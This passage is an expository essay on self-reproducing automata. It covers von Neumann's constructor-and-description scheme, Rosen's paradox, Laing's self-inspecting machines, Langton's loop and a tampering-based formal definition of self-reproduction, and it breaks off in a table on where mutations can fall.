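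In the expression run(*t*, *t*), the same number serves once as the program and once as its input.

According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, the self-reproduction of automata is now "just one application" of Kleene's theorem. That is a fair description of the logic, but the theorem is about programs and their outputs. A quine prints its own text and stops, and nothing more happens until somebody runs that text. Sayama points out that a constructor's product, by contrast, is as active as the constructor and starts building too.

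Norton has built both kinds of self-copying computer. In the first, a program of 27 instructions makes a simulated computer of 17,598 units print a full specification of itself, including its memory and tape, but something outside the network must turn that specification into a running computer. In the second, the same computer is stored as a network of 36,080 records, and the program builds a working copy in the next memory bank without that outside step.

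### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the notion of a self-reproducing automaton "appears to contain an internal inconsistency" (quoted in Löfgren 1968, *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*). Rosen treated an automaton as a function that turns inputs into outputs. If the automaton produces itself, the function must be one of its own outputs.

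This looks like a problem in set theory, where mathematicians usually define a function as a set of input-output pairs. If a function *f* turns some input *a* into *f*, the pair (*a*, *f*) is a member of *f*. But *f* is also part of that pair, so the chain of membership leads from *f* back to *f*. Many versions of set theory rule out such loops with the *axiom of restriction*.

S. G. Guttman replied in 1966 that the difficulty disappears if an automaton produces another that differs from it, however slightly. Löfgren showed that this does not work when the producer's function is contained in the product's function. The product's function then also includes the input-output pair whose output is the product itself, so the circularity returns.

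Löfgren replied that Rosen had found a conflict with one axiom, not a contradiction in the idea. The other axioms of the set theory he considered neither require nor forbid the loops. He also proved that a function that reproduces itself in Rosen's strict sense can be added without contradiction to another system, the philosopher W. V. Quine's *New Foundations*, if that system is consistent.

A simpler reply is enough for von Neumann's machine. Löfgren distinguished "complete" self-reproduction, in which a thing accounts for everything it needs, from the ordinary kind, which takes the parts and their properties as given. Von Neumann's machine is of the ordinary kind, and Löfgren noted that Kleene's theorem shows it to be free of logical difficulty. The self-printing program shows why. Program *n* prints the number *n*, not the function it computes, so the function is not among its own outputs.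 Similarly, A produces an arrangement of parts that behaves as its parent does, but the arrangement is an object, not the parent's behaviour, so no loop arises.

Rosen's own model of a living thing ran into a related problem. It has one function that turns raw materials into products, another that repairs the first, and a third that replaces the repair function. *Replication via Invalidating the Applicability of the Fixed Point Theorem* (2008) points out that functions with all the properties Rosen required cannot exist in ordinary set theory, because assuming they do leads to a paradox like Bertrand Russell's about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. One treatment uses *hypersets*, sets that may contain themselves, so that the circularity no longer causes a contradiction.

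Rosen's case still has supporters. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, credit him with showing that von Neumann's automaton is a logically inconsistent model of living systems. They give two reasons: it confuses what makes a product with what the product is made from, and it confuses a universal computer with a universal constructor. They hold that an organism produces the things that keep it going, as when a cell makes the enzymes that run it.

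This points to a real difference, since von Neumann's machine builds a new A, B and C for its offspring but does not maintain its own. The difference is a reason to doubt that the machine is a good model of an organism, but it does not show that the machine is impossible. Norton's checked example is strong evidence that the scheme contains no contradiction.

Rubin and colleagues also defend Rosen's claim that no computer can fully simulate such an organism. They reply that a published model, which appears to refute the claim, allows computations that never end. If every computation must finish, they argue, deciding whether an arbitrary system of this kind will complete its loops is subject to Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether a program will stop. They acknowledge that the wider dispute remains open. Turing's result rules out a general method, but not a proof that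 a particular machine completes its cycle.

Sayama draws a different connection with Turing. In Turing's proof, a machine that tries to work out its own behaviour has to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. Sayama sees the same pattern in a line of constructors that build constructors, and suggests that a reproducing organism embodies an endless attempt to solve Turing's problem. The likeness is real, but the simulating machine never gets an answer because each level has to wait for the one inside it, whereas a constructor finishes and releases its offspring without waiting for that offspring to reproduce.

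## Why build from a description and not from the machine itself

In von Neumann's scheme, every machine must carry a description of itself and copy it for each offspring. A machine that could examine itself and build a copy from what it found would not need a description. Von Neumann considered this alternative in his 1949 lectures and again in his later manuscript. He gave three arguments against it, which concern the shape of machines, the disturbance that examination causes, and logical paradox.

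### The shape of a machine

In the 1949 lectures, von Neumann imagined a machine shop with a tool that examines any object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds a copy from the list. The tool could also copy a tool like itself, which he called "quite close to self-reproduction". But the tool makes a description of the object before it builds the copy, so it is simpler to start with the description.

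Making the list is also hard. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so a tool that reaches a girder from the left and later from below may list it twice unless it keeps track of what it has already listed. A chain avoids this problem because the tool can start at one end and work through to the other. Von Neumann therefore let his copier duplicate the chain that holds the description, as the one exception to his rule against copying objects directly.

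This argument assumes that the body is not a chain, that its description can be one, and that the first machine gets its description from somewhere else. It shows only that descriptions save work. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp go further in *Who Needs Genomes?*, where they consider it effectively impossible to inspect a solid object without dismantling it, because the outer parts block access to the inner ones. An inspector can reach every link of a chain without taking it apart, and can perhaps read a flat object from above. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar objection to inspecting solid machines from a critic, Friedman, who could not see how sensors would reach the inside of a machine made of trillions of trillions of molecular parts.

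### The disturbance that examination causes

On von Neumann's grid, a machine determines a cell's state by sending signals into it and observing the response. If the cell belongs to a working machine, the signals may set off activity elsewhere and change cells not yet examined. A copy built from these observations might not match the original as it was at any moment.

Von Neumann wanted the copier to work on something *quiescent*, meaning that examination leaves it unchanged. He wrote "quasi-quiescent" because the object has to stay unchanged only under the examiner's signals. A string of marks can meet this condition, while a working machine usually cannot.

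McMullin and colleagues point out that this argument does not directly apply to von Neumann's own grid, where almost any machine can be put into a quiescent state. However, von Neumann thought it was less demanding for a new machine to stay inactive during construction than for a description to stay unchanged while a machine reads it. An examiner's signals might start the new machine by accident.

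Freitas and Merkle note that a machine on the grid also cannot send out an arm to identify all the cells of another machine. A designer could change the rules to allow this, but the arm might have to pass through the other machine and then restore the cells it had altered.

### Richard's paradox

Von Neumann's third argument concerns a machine that has no description of itself and tries to produce one by examining itself. He thought this would very likely fail, because it would probably lead to paradoxes like the one the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905.

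To see the paradox, imagine a numbered list of every English expression that defines a function whose value is 0 or 1 for each whole number *n*. The list might begin like this:

| Expression | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "1 if *n* is odd, otherwise 0" | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| 1: "1 if *n* is less than 2, otherwise 0" | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| 2: "1 if *n* is more than 5, otherwise 0" | 0 | 0 | **0** |

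The expression "the opposite of the value that expression *n* gives for *n*" reverses the bold values, so its values begin 1, 0, 1. It is an English expression that defines a function of the right kind, so it must be on the list. But it differs from expression 0 when *n* is 0, from expression 1 when *n* is 1, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Burks concluded that no consistent language can contain such an expression.

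Von Neumann planned a footnote about Turing here but never wrote it. Burks thought he probably had in mind Turing's proof that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will eventually stop. The proof uses a list of machines that print 0s and 1s for ever. If some machine could pick these out from all the others, a designer could use it to build a machine whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit printed by the nth machine on the list. The new machine would print for ever, so it would have to be on the list, but its output would differ from that of every machine on the list.

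The contradiction comes from asking what every machine on an endless list will do. The argument would apply to self-inspection only if describing a machine required answering such a question, and listing its parts does not. An inspector that records "girder, girder, muscle" makes no prediction about behaviour. Von Neumann did not derive a contradiction from self-inspection, and his wording was tentative.

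### Laing's self-inspecting machines

In the 1970s, Richard Laing designed machines that von Neumann had thought were probably impossible. Freitas and Merkle describe the machines' bodies as chains of molecule-like parts. Two chains touch at one point and slide along each other. The active part at that point can change the state of the part opposite, move the chain or cut a link. The machine takes new parts from its surroundings and adds them to the end of a chain.

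One of Laing's machines starts with a special-purpose constructor, a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer. The special-purpose constructor has built-in instructions for making four helpers, but the machine has no description of itself. It reproduces as follows:

1. The special-purpose constructor builds an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies the parts of the original machine. The inferrer uses this information to direct the new general-purpose constructor, which builds an "emitter".
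3. The emitter produces a description of the original machine.
4. The new destroyer removes the emitter.
5. The original destroyer removes the four helpers.
6. The original general-purpose constructor uses the description to build a copy of the original machine.
7. The original destroyer removes the description.

The analyser does not have to examine itself, because it is temporary and not part of the machine being described. The cycle finishes without a paradox, so Laing's design refutes von Neumann's third argument as a general claim. This version still makes a description but keeps it only briefly. In other versions, the machine acts on each observation immediately and never stores the whole description.

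Laing also found ways around the problem of disturbance. One scheme uses two identical machines, one active and one passive. The active machine reads the passive one twice and builds two more machines, one of each kind, so one pair becomes two. In another scheme, two machines take turns, each staying passive while the other reads and copies it. No machine has to stay passive permanently, but the passive machine serves as a description, and this description needs as many parts as a whole machine.

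These designs barely weaken the argument from shape, because their bodies are chains. Laing expected some of the chains to fold into three-dimensional forms after construction, so the finished machine need not be straight. But the method works only for machines that another machine can read and build as a chain, so it can't be used to inspect a solid block of parts.

The other drawback of self-inspection is that offspring inherit damage. Laing noted that any characteristics the parent acquired would reappear in its offspring. Suppose each machine has 10,000 parts, and in every generation one part on average changes in a way that does not prevent reproduction. With self-inspection these changes add up, and after 50 generations a machine differs from the first one in about 50 parts. If each machine builds from a stored description, changes to its body are not passed on. Errors in the description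 still accumulate, but one inactive string is easier to protect than an entire working body.

Inheriting changes could also be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle report a warning from Peter Silcox about a self-inspecting machine with a subsystem that prevents evolution. If damage disabled this subsystem, the machine's offspring would inherit the defect, and their descendants could reproduce in ways the designers never intended. Freitas and Merkle conclude that designers should spread such controls throughout the machine, so that offspring without them could not function.

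Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian tried self-inspection with a physical object, a transistor circuit made from LEGO parts. The circuit receives information about its own layout, which provides the commands for assembling another. It uses these commands to direct a larger robotic system, which builds the replica. The process uses no stored instructions for building the circuit, but the robotic system does not reproduce.

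### Worms that read their own tails

A 1996 design by Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai avoids the problem of disturbance by using up the original as it reads it. Sayama's *Self-Replicating Worms That Increase Structural Complexity through Gene Transmission* describes how it works. A worm is a line of connected cells on a grid. The last cell in its tail records which way the next part of the body lies, passes this information forward and disappears. When the signal reaches the head, the worm grows a new cell in the recorded direction. The worm therefore keeps moving, and its shape passes repeatedly from body to code and back.

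A worm reproduces by branching. When the tail cell at a fork disappears, the two branches separate, and each carries the code for growing another fork. Even a two-cell worm can reproduce this way.

Many shapes can reproduce this way, but only because the rule for every cell on the grid includes the machinery for reading and building. The body also needs a tail where the reading can start, which a closed loop lacks. In some of Sayama's simulations, loops in the starting pattern grew into static webs that kept spreading.

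Sayama changed the rules so that colliding worms pass code to each other. In some runs on a 200-by-200-cell grid, the average length of the worms and the number of branches increased and then levelled off. Copying became less accurate at the same time, because crowded worms lacked room to grow the shapes in their code.

### Copying without a separate description

Some objects reproduce without a description or an inspector. McMullin and colleagues call this *template reproduction*, because the parent itself is the pattern for the copy. Their examples include RNA, DNA and photocopies. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, A, C, G and U. A normally pairs with U, and C with G, so a strand with the sequence AACG attracts the units UUGC. When this new strand attracts its own partners, they form AACG again. If one unit in the original changes, later copies have the change too.

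Template copying shows that heritable change does not require a separate description. It is consistent with the argument from shape, because an RNA strand is the kind of chain that von Neumann considered easy to copy. The strand also has to be open and accessible during copying.

Computer memory removes both restrictions. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, small programs compete for space in a shared memory. A program can read any memory location without changing it, so a large and complicated program is no harder to inspect than a simple one. According to McMullin and colleagues, these programs don't need a separate description to avoid problems of shape or disturbance, and they reproduce by copying themselves directly.

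In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Taylor thinks Tierra is closer to von Neumann's scheme than it looks. In his view, the stored program is the description, and its behaviour when run corresponds to the machine. The description's interpreter is part of the operating system, which the program does not copy. So whether the program copies "itself" or its description depends on where one draws the machine's boundary.

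Taylor also points out that copying a tape is a form of self-inspection. Von Neumann's design limits inspection to the one part that is easy to inspect. The biologist C. H. Waddington saw a similar division of work in living things, which need both a store unreactive enough to be reliable and something that interacts with its surroundings.

Direct copying works only for things that can act as their own templates. McMullin and colleagues suggest another drawback, that it fixes the relation between the thing copied and the resulting machine. With a separate description, this relation could change if the part that reads the description changed.

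To test this possibility, they gave Tierra a program that builds its offspring by translating a description with a lookup table, which the description also specifies. Some descendants had a changed table and still reproduced accurately. When the researchers put the description from one of them into the original program, the program could not rebuild that descendant because it translated the description differently. The experiment showed that such changes in translation can occur, though the researchers did not expect changes this simple to make much difference to evolution.

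### Does accurate reproduction require a recipe?

In *Constructor Theory of Life*, the physicist Chiara Marletto (2014) makes a stronger argument for descriptions. She asks what accurate self-reproduction requires when the laws of physics do not already contain the designs of living things. She calls these "no-design laws". Under such laws, plentiful simple materials such as water and small molecules can do only a few simple jobs, with limited accuracy. They cannot produce anything that does a complicated job well just by acting on one another. A law that made bacteria appear spontaneously, or a force that copied a bacterium atom by atom, would violate these conditions.

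Marletto works in *constructor theory*, which expresses the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. She uses "constructor" more broadly than von Neumann did, for anything that can bring about a transformation and remain able to do it again. Her main example is a car factory, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither the laws nor the simple materials can build a car accurately by themselves. The factory must therefore divide the job into smaller steps that are not specific to that car, and go on dividing them until they are simple enough to happen naturally.
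2. Since the equipment for these steps could also make other things, something must specify which steps to take, and when. This is the *recipe*.
3. Everything wears out, so the factory must replace both its equipment and its recipe to keep working.
4. The factory can rebuild the equipment by following the recipe. A new recipe cannot come from the laws, and using another recipe to make it would start an endless regress. The factory therefore has to copy the old recipe one unit at a time, without interpreting it.
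5. Copying sometimes goes wrong. To correct errors, the factory needs units with a limited set of permitted values, like letters or digits. If every value in a continuous range were allowed, it could not recognise any of them as a mistake.

A self-reproducing machine has to build a copy of itself without outside help. Marletto concludes that it needs a digital recipe, a copier and a constructor, as in von Neumann's scheme. The recipe can leave out whatever happens naturally, such as a simple chemical reaction. Errors in building the new body do not pass to later generations, because they are built from the recipe.

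Marletto uses the same reasoning against inspection. A three-dimensional scanner reproducing a bacterium without a recipe would have no standard for telling a damaged part from a sound one, which would limit the accuracy of the copy. An organism that copied its whole body would have the same problem, and its errors would build up over the generations.

Laing's machines do not refute this argument because they do not meet its conditions. Their parts follow exact rules and do not wear out, and their surroundings supply ready-made components. Marletto similarly thinks von Neumann's grid model is too far from real physics to settle the question. Her claim also covers only accurate reproduction. Short RNA strands can copy themselves crudely without a separate body, and she thinks this would be enough for natural selection to begin. She does not say how accurate reproduction must be before a recipe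 becomes necessary.

Her claim that inspection has no standard for finding errors is open to challenge. Suppose a machine inspects three passive copies of itself and, for each part, builds the version that at least two of them share. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of a fault in a given part, the chance that two or more are faulty there is about three in a million. The machine can correct many errors by comparing the copies, provided it can inspect every part and the parts come in distinct kinds.

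Even so, the three passive bodies act as a digital record, which the machine copies unit by unit. This suggests that Marletto has shown the need for such a record more convincingly than the need for a special kind of object to hold it. RNA may be able to serve as both record and copier, since a strand can also fold and act as a catalyst. In principle, a folded strand could copy an open strand with the same sequence, much as Laing's active machine reads its passive twin.

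*Tests of constructor theory* (2026) repeats the claim that accurate self-reproduction under no-design laws requires von Neumann's logic. It proposes experiments to test the underlying idea that the persistence of life depends on information in physical objects that can bring about transformations. The experiments would not verify constructor theory as a whole.

In claiming that a recipe is necessary, Marletto also assumes that the machine has only simple raw materials. She admits that this is stricter than real life, where organisms can feed on other organisms, but considers the restriction harmless because anything possible with simple materials is also possible with richer ones. That is a good defence of her conclusion that accurate reproduction is possible, but it does not show that a recipe is always necessary, because richer surroundings can supply things the recipe would otherwise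 have to specify. The LEGO circuit's surroundings, for example, supply the robotic system that assembles its replica.

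## Self-reproduction told apart from being copied

When a robot rebuilds a LEGO circuit, the circuit is hardly reproducing itself. Von Neumann's kinematic machine does far more of its own copying, though it too depends on ready-made parts. Deciding where self-reproduction begins means separating what the object contributes from what its surroundings contribute. Separating them is difficult with physical parts but easier on von Neumann's grid, where everything follows from a starting pattern and one fixed rule.

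### The machine on the grid

Von Neumann at first imagined the grid in three dimensions. Freitas and Merkle report that his colleague Herman Goldstine remembered him buying the largest box of Tinker Toys he could get and building cells with them. Goldstine and another colleague, Julian Bigelow, then showed him how to use two dimensions instead, and von Neumann gave the toys to a friend's son.

The grid he settled on is an endless checkerboard. Each square, or *cell*, is in one of 29 states. All the cells change together at each time step, and a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and the present states of the four cells that share an edge with it. The same rule applies to every cell, which, as Burks points out, prevents a designer from building a particular machine into the grid by varying the rule from place to place.

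| Kind of cell | States | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Stays blank until a pulse arrives |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Points in one of four directions and passes a pulse on after one step; its pulses erase special transmission cells |
| Special transmission | 8 | Works in the same way, but its pulses erase ordinary transmission cells and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Sends a pulse after two steps if every ordinary transmission cell pointing into it has sent one; can also split a signal |
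| Sensitised | 8 | Serves as a temporary stage between a blank cell and a finished one |

To build a cell, a machine sends a short code into a blank square, in which 1 is a pulse and 0 is a time step without one. The code 1111 produces a confluent cell, and 1010 produces an ordinary transmission cell that points down. The machine reaches distant squares with a *constructing arm*, a double line of transmission cells that it grows into blank space. Pulses travelling along the two lines combine at the tip to lengthen the arm, shorten it or set a cell. The machine first stretches the arm across the building site and then sets cells as it draws the arm back, so the arm never has to pass through finished cells.

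The tape is a line of cells in which a blank cell stands for 0 and a downward-pointing cell for 1. To read a cell, the machine sends the sequence 10101 through it. If the cell points down, the whole sequence comes out. If it is blank, the first four steps (1010) turn it into a downward-pointing cell, and only the last pulse gets through. Reading a 0 therefore changes it to a 1, and the machine has to change it back to preserve the description.

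The constructor can make only patterns that start out passive, and no constructor on this grid can make every possible pattern. Burks gives the example of a sensitised cell surrounded by quiet confluent cells. Confluent cells cannot build, so this pattern can exist only if it is there at the start.

### From manuscript to working machine

Von Neumann's manuscript contains the rule and the designs of the basic devices, such as *pulsers*, which turn one pulse into a chosen sequence, and *decoders*, which respond to a chosen sequence. It breaks off before the tape unit is quite complete. Some of its errors carry over into later devices because these contain earlier ones, and correcting the worst took considerable redesign. In the closing chapter of the 1966 book, Burks completed the tape unit and added the constructing arm and the unit that directs it.

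That was a design on paper, and nobody ran it for decades. In the 1960s Edgar Codd designed a different machine that needed only eight states per cell. But Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, considered Codd's machine as complex as a modern digital computer and knew of no simulation of either machine.

Umberto Pesavento built the first working version with Renato Nobili in 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) explains how they changed the rule to simplify the design. Two signal lines on a flat grid cannot cross without interfering. Von Neumann used a "coded channel", in which each signal gets its own code, travels along a shared line and leaves at the exit assigned to that code. This channel is bulky and handles only one signal at a time. Pesavento gave the confluent cell three more states, bringing the automaton's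 total to 32, so that two signals can pass straight through it. He also let the cell store one bit, and replaced many of the original devices with smaller ones.

The three extra states are convenient but not necessary. Pesavento describes another change to the rule that would let signals cross with only 29 states, because a cell could detect a crossing from the cells around it.

His machine copies the tape first, then builds. In one example, the whole job takes 449,127 steps, including about 280,000 for measuring and copying the tape and about 127,000 for building the object the tape describes and starting it. Pesavento did not think such machines were good models of living things, because they are rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults.

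### When the rule does the copying

A grid can also easily produce copies without any machine. Burks imagined cells with two states, off and on, and a rule that turns a cell on if any neighbour is on. With four neighbours per cell, one "on" cell becomes 5, then 13, then 25. Each "on" cell contains no instructions and builds nothing, though it seems to reproduce itself in the neighbouring cells.

A slightly different rule gives much more impressive results. Under the *parity rule*, a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. Starting from one cell, two steps produce four separate ones:

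```
step 0        step 1        step 2
. . . . .     . . . . .     . . # . .
. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
. . # . .     . # . # .     # . . . #
. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
. . . . .     . . . . .     . . # . .
```

At step 1, each diagonal cell has two neighbours that are on and the centre has four. Both numbers are even, so those cells are off at step 2. The same cancelling happens at every power of two. After 2ᵏ steps, any starting pattern becomes four copies of itself, each 2ᵏ cells from the original position. The copies don't overlap if 2ᵏ is large enough compared with the pattern. A picture 100 cells square becomes four exact copies after 128 steps and sixteen after 1,152.

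Doubrovinski's *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves that the parity rule copies every pattern in this way, including a completely random one. Langton used a similar rule as an example of what does not count as self-reproduction, writing that the first cell "got reproduced" by the physics of the grid.

### Complexity and mutation as tests

Burks suggested requiring some minimum complexity, for example that a self-reproducing object also be a Turing machine. This requirement excludes the spreading cell, and von Neumann's machine can meet it if the designer adds a universal computer to the constructor.

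However, requiring a self-reproducing object to be a Turing machine excludes too much. Langton made this objection to a related requirement, that the object be a universal constructor. Nobody has shown that any natural organism is a universal constructor, and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly were not. Those molecules seem just as unlikely to have been Turing machines.

Complexity also has little to do with which thing does the copying. The parity rule copies a random picture of any size, so requiring only complexity would count this as self-reproduction. Burks's stricter requirement has a similar weakness outside the grid. A computer file may contain a program that can run any other program, but the operating system still does the copying.

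Von Neumann used a different test. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he regarded crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and wanted his machines to have "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) also treats crystals as a borderline case, but on the grounds that a regularly growing pattern has no distinct individuals.

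Von Neumann's own machine passes this test. *von neumann universal constructor* (2020) describes a demonstration in which someone altered the tape of a second-generation machine by hand. Later generations displayed the resulting drawing of a flower and passed the alteration on to their offspring. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that only changes to the description are heritable in this scheme, not changes to the machine itself.

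But patterns under the parity rule also pass von Neumann's test. If someone switches on one extra cell in the picture, every later copy has the extra cell. A stray mark on a photocopied page likewise appears on copies of that copy. The test identifies things that could evolve, which was a large part of von Neumann's interest, but it does not show what does the copying.

### Langton's loop

Langton wanted to take the "self" in self-reproduction seriously. He held that the parent should direct the building of its offspring and be "primarily", though not totally, responsible for it. He took his practical criterion from von Neumann's double use of the description, requiring the object to treat its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy.

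To show how little this requires, he designed a loop that has no tape, no universal constructor and only eight states per cell. Its instructions circulate inside it. In this drawing, `#` is the outer wall, `A` is a signal to advance, `L` is half of a signal to turn left, `o` is the tail that follows each signal, and a dot is empty channel:

```
  # # # # # # # #
# . A o . L o . L #
# o # # # # # # o #
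# A #         # . #
# . #         # . #
# o #         # . #
# A #         # . #
# . # # # # # # . # # # # #
# o A . o A . o A . . . . . #
  # # # # # # # # # # # # #
```

The loop reproduces as follows:

1. The signals travel anticlockwise. Each one splits in two where the arm leaves the loop at the lower right. One copy stays in the loop and the other goes down the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, each `A` extends the channel by one cell, and two `L` signals in a row make it turn left. The six `A`s and two `L`s therefore build one side and one corner.
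3. The signals go round the loop again and build the next side. After three left turns, the tip runs into the arm's own earlier section and fuses with it, which closes a new loop.
4. Signals already in the arm keep circulating in the new loop as its instructions. The connection to the parent then disappears.

The whole process takes 151 steps, according to Sayama (1998), in *Self-reproduction of the SR loop*.

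Langton had to fit the instructions for building a loop into a loop of the same size. This was difficult because in Codd's system, a signal sequence six cells long extended a channel by just one cell. Langton first made the loop square, so that one set of instructions could be used four times, once for each side. The instructions were still too long, so he changed the rule of the grid to make each signal do more. One signal now extends the channel, instead of Codd's two, and two signals make a left turn, instead of four.

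The loop meets Langton's criterion, because the junction copies each signal and the tip carries it out. But his second saving moved part of the job from the object into the rule, and a designer could move still more. Wikipedia's *Byl's loop* lists Langton's loop at 86 cells and a later loop by John Byl at only 12 cells and six states. Burks had already seen that, taken to the extreme, this would make self-reproduction not hard to achieve, if every cell could be a general-purpose computer. Applying Langton's "primarily" requires some measure of how much work the parent does, and he did not provide one.

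### A definition based on tampering

Doubrovinski's definition, from November 2026, identifies which part of an object is its *code* and which is its *machine* by what happens when someone interferes with the object. He bases this on von Neumann's scheme, in which offspring inherit changes to the description but not damage to the machine.

A small example shows why interference is necessary. Suppose that an object consists of a tape, 1011, and a machine, 10, which matches the first two digits of the tape. In each of two imaginary worlds, every object has two offspring with the same tape as their parent. In the first world, the offspring's machines are built from the first two digits of the tape, while in the second they are copied from the parent's machine. Both worlds fill up with identical objects, so nobody could ever tell the worlds apart just by watching. But if someone changes the first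 object's machine to 11, its offspring have the machine 10 in the first world and 11 in the second.

The full definition also needs a way to express that one thing determines another, and Doubrovinski uses *Kolmogorov complexity* for this. K(x | y) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If K(x | y) is small, working out x from y takes very little extra information. The programs in the definition also receive the rule of the grid, so information already in the rule does not count as the object's own.

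An object is a self-reproducer if someone can divide it into a code and a machine that meet four conditions, where *c* and *k* are fixed allowances in bits:

1. **Proliferation.** For every number N, there is a time when at least N separate descendants exist. The parent must account for what is in each descendant, its surroundings alone must not, and it must be possible to recover the parent from the descendant, all to within *k* bits.
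2. **Heritability.** If someone replaces the contents of the code region, then for at least half of all possible replacements, the offspring reveals the replacement to within *k* bits. If someone replaces the contents of the machine region, then for at least half of all replacements, the place where the offspring should be holds at most *k* bits of information about the change.
3. **Decodability.** K(machine | rule, code) ≤ *c*, so the machine can be worked out from the code. The allowance *c* is about the length of the decoding procedure.
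4. **Agency.** If someone blanks out the machine and leaves the code, the number of copies of the code stays below some fixed limit for ever.

The second condition treats a machine that is too damaged to reproduce as one that does not pass on its damage.

Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes both kinds of trivial copying. The spreading cell fails the proliferation requirement because its "on" area remains a single connected patch as it grows, so the number of separate objects never increases. Patterns under the parity rule multiply, but they fail the agency requirement because the rule goes on copying the rest of the pattern no matter which part is called the machine and erased.

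He also shows why the rule has to be taken into account. Suppose a rule copies an object only if its machine is a particular string of 20 binary digits, like a password. The rule already contains the password, so a working machine adds nothing to it, even though the machine looks remarkably well designed because only about one in a million would work.

The four conditions still admit objects that do very little. Suppose a rule copies any code next to a "catalyst" cell and places a new catalyst beside each copy. One catalyst and a long string of code could then qualify, although the rule does nearly all the copying. Doubrovinski therefore adds a measure of how much the object does, defined as the complexity, given the rule, of the simplest machinery that could replace the parent's machine and still produce the original kind of offspring. This complexity is close to zero for the catalyst.

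He acknowledges that a short program might find a working machine by searching through all the candidates, which would give even von Neumann's elaborate machine a low score on this measure. As an alternative, he proposes the length of the shortest proof that some machinery would produce copies without limit. A search can confirm that a machine has made a million copies, but not that it will never stop, so searching does not shorten the proof. He expects von Neumann's machine to score much higher than the catalyst on this second measure, but he has not proved it.

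### Whether von Neumann's machine qualifies

Doubrovinski designed the definition to include von Neumann's machine, but he does not prove that it does. He proves that the machine qualifies if three hypotheses hold, and he conjectures that some complete version of it satisfies them all:

- The machine produces unlimited exact copies of itself that become separate from one another.
- Changes to the tape are heritable, and changes to the machine are not.
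- A tape without a machine does not multiply.

The last should be easy to check, because the tape is a passive line of cells. Doubrovinski considers the first to be the main thing to prove. Offspring on a flat grid may run into each other, and a simulation can check only a limited number of generations. Someone also has to choose an exact design, since von Neumann never specified every cell of his, and complete versions such as Pesavento's use a different rule.

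The hypothesis about heritability looks doubtful as it stands. The definition covers every possible replacement of the code with any of the 29 states, but the tape uses only two of them. A random filling of 100 cells with 29 states contains about 486 bits of information. A copier that writes only blank and downward-pointing cells can record at most 100 bits in the same space, so the offspring's tape could not hold enough information to identify the filling.

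Limiting the replacements to the tape's own two marks would not be enough for Pesavento's machine. It counts each 11011 group it reads and changes phase when the count reaches certain values. A random tape would contain that group about once in every 32 groups of five, which would throw off the count and soon make the copying go wrong. Living cells have a similar problem, because very few random strings of DNA would keep a cell alive long enough to copy them. A narrower condition would probably work better, such as one that considers only small changes, or changes to the description of a payload.

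The definition is also narrower than the ordinary idea of self-reproduction. It would exclude a Laing machine that inspects its own body and passes on any damage, even though that machine does all its own building. It is best understood as defining one kind of self-reproduction, in which a machine builds its offspring from a description. Within that kind, it separates building from copying more precisely than the earlier criteria do. Doubrovinski posed the question and directed the project, and Anthropic's AI system Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the definition and wrote the proofs about self-reproduction.

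The table applies each test to the main cases. Doubrovinski does not discuss crystals or photocopies, but both fail his agency condition for the same reason as the parity patterns. If someone covers part of a page, the photocopier still copies the rest. In the table, the constructor has its own description, and the copier has a description of some other machine.

| Case | What does the copying | Burks: is it a Turing machine? | Von Neumann: are changes heritable? | Langton: does it both interpret and copy its information? | Doubrovinski: does it qualify? |
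|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | The physics of crystal growth | No | No | No | No |
| Spreading cell | The rule | No | No, it has nothing to vary | No | No (proved) |
| Pattern under the parity rule | The rule | No | Yes | No | No (proved) |
| Langton's loop | The loop, with much help from the rule | No | Not shown | Yes | Not settled |
| Constructor alone | The constructor, which builds one copy that has no description | Only if it includes a computer | No | No, it only interprets | No, the copy has no code |
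| Copier alone | The copier, which copies the description but not itself | No | Only in the description | No, it only copies | No, the parent is not recoverable from the copy |
| Photocopied page | The photocopier | No | Yes | No | No |
| Full machine | The machine | Yes, if it includes a computer | Yes | Yes | Conjectured |

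## Heritable change and the growth of complexity

Von Neumann's full machine can pass changes on to its descendants, but only if they occur in certain places. In the Illinois lectures, he defined a mutation as a random change to one element of the machine or its description, and considered each place where one could occur.

### Where a random change can fall

Suppose the machine has a payload, D, and so consists of (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). A change to A, B or C themselves will usually prevent the machine from completing its reproduction. A faulty controller, for instance, may start the constructor at the wrong time or never release the offspring. Von Neumann called such a mutation lethal. If the machine does reproduce, its offspring will normally be sound, because A builds them from a description that has not changed. The main exception is a fault that makes the copier miscopy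 a mark, which puts the error in the offspring's description.

A change to the description does not affect the machine that carries it and appears first in the offspring. If the changed marks specify A, B or C, the offspring has a faulty part, and von Neumann expected it to be sterile. If they specify the payload, the offspring has a different payload, D′, but can reproduce as well as its parent did:

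(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

| Where the change falls | Effect on this machine | Effect on its offspring | Heritable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | Usually cannot reproduce completely | Usually no working offspring | No |
| Payload D | Has a faulty payload but still reproduces | None | No |
| Description of A, B or C | None | Usually sterile | Only if the offspring can still reproduce |
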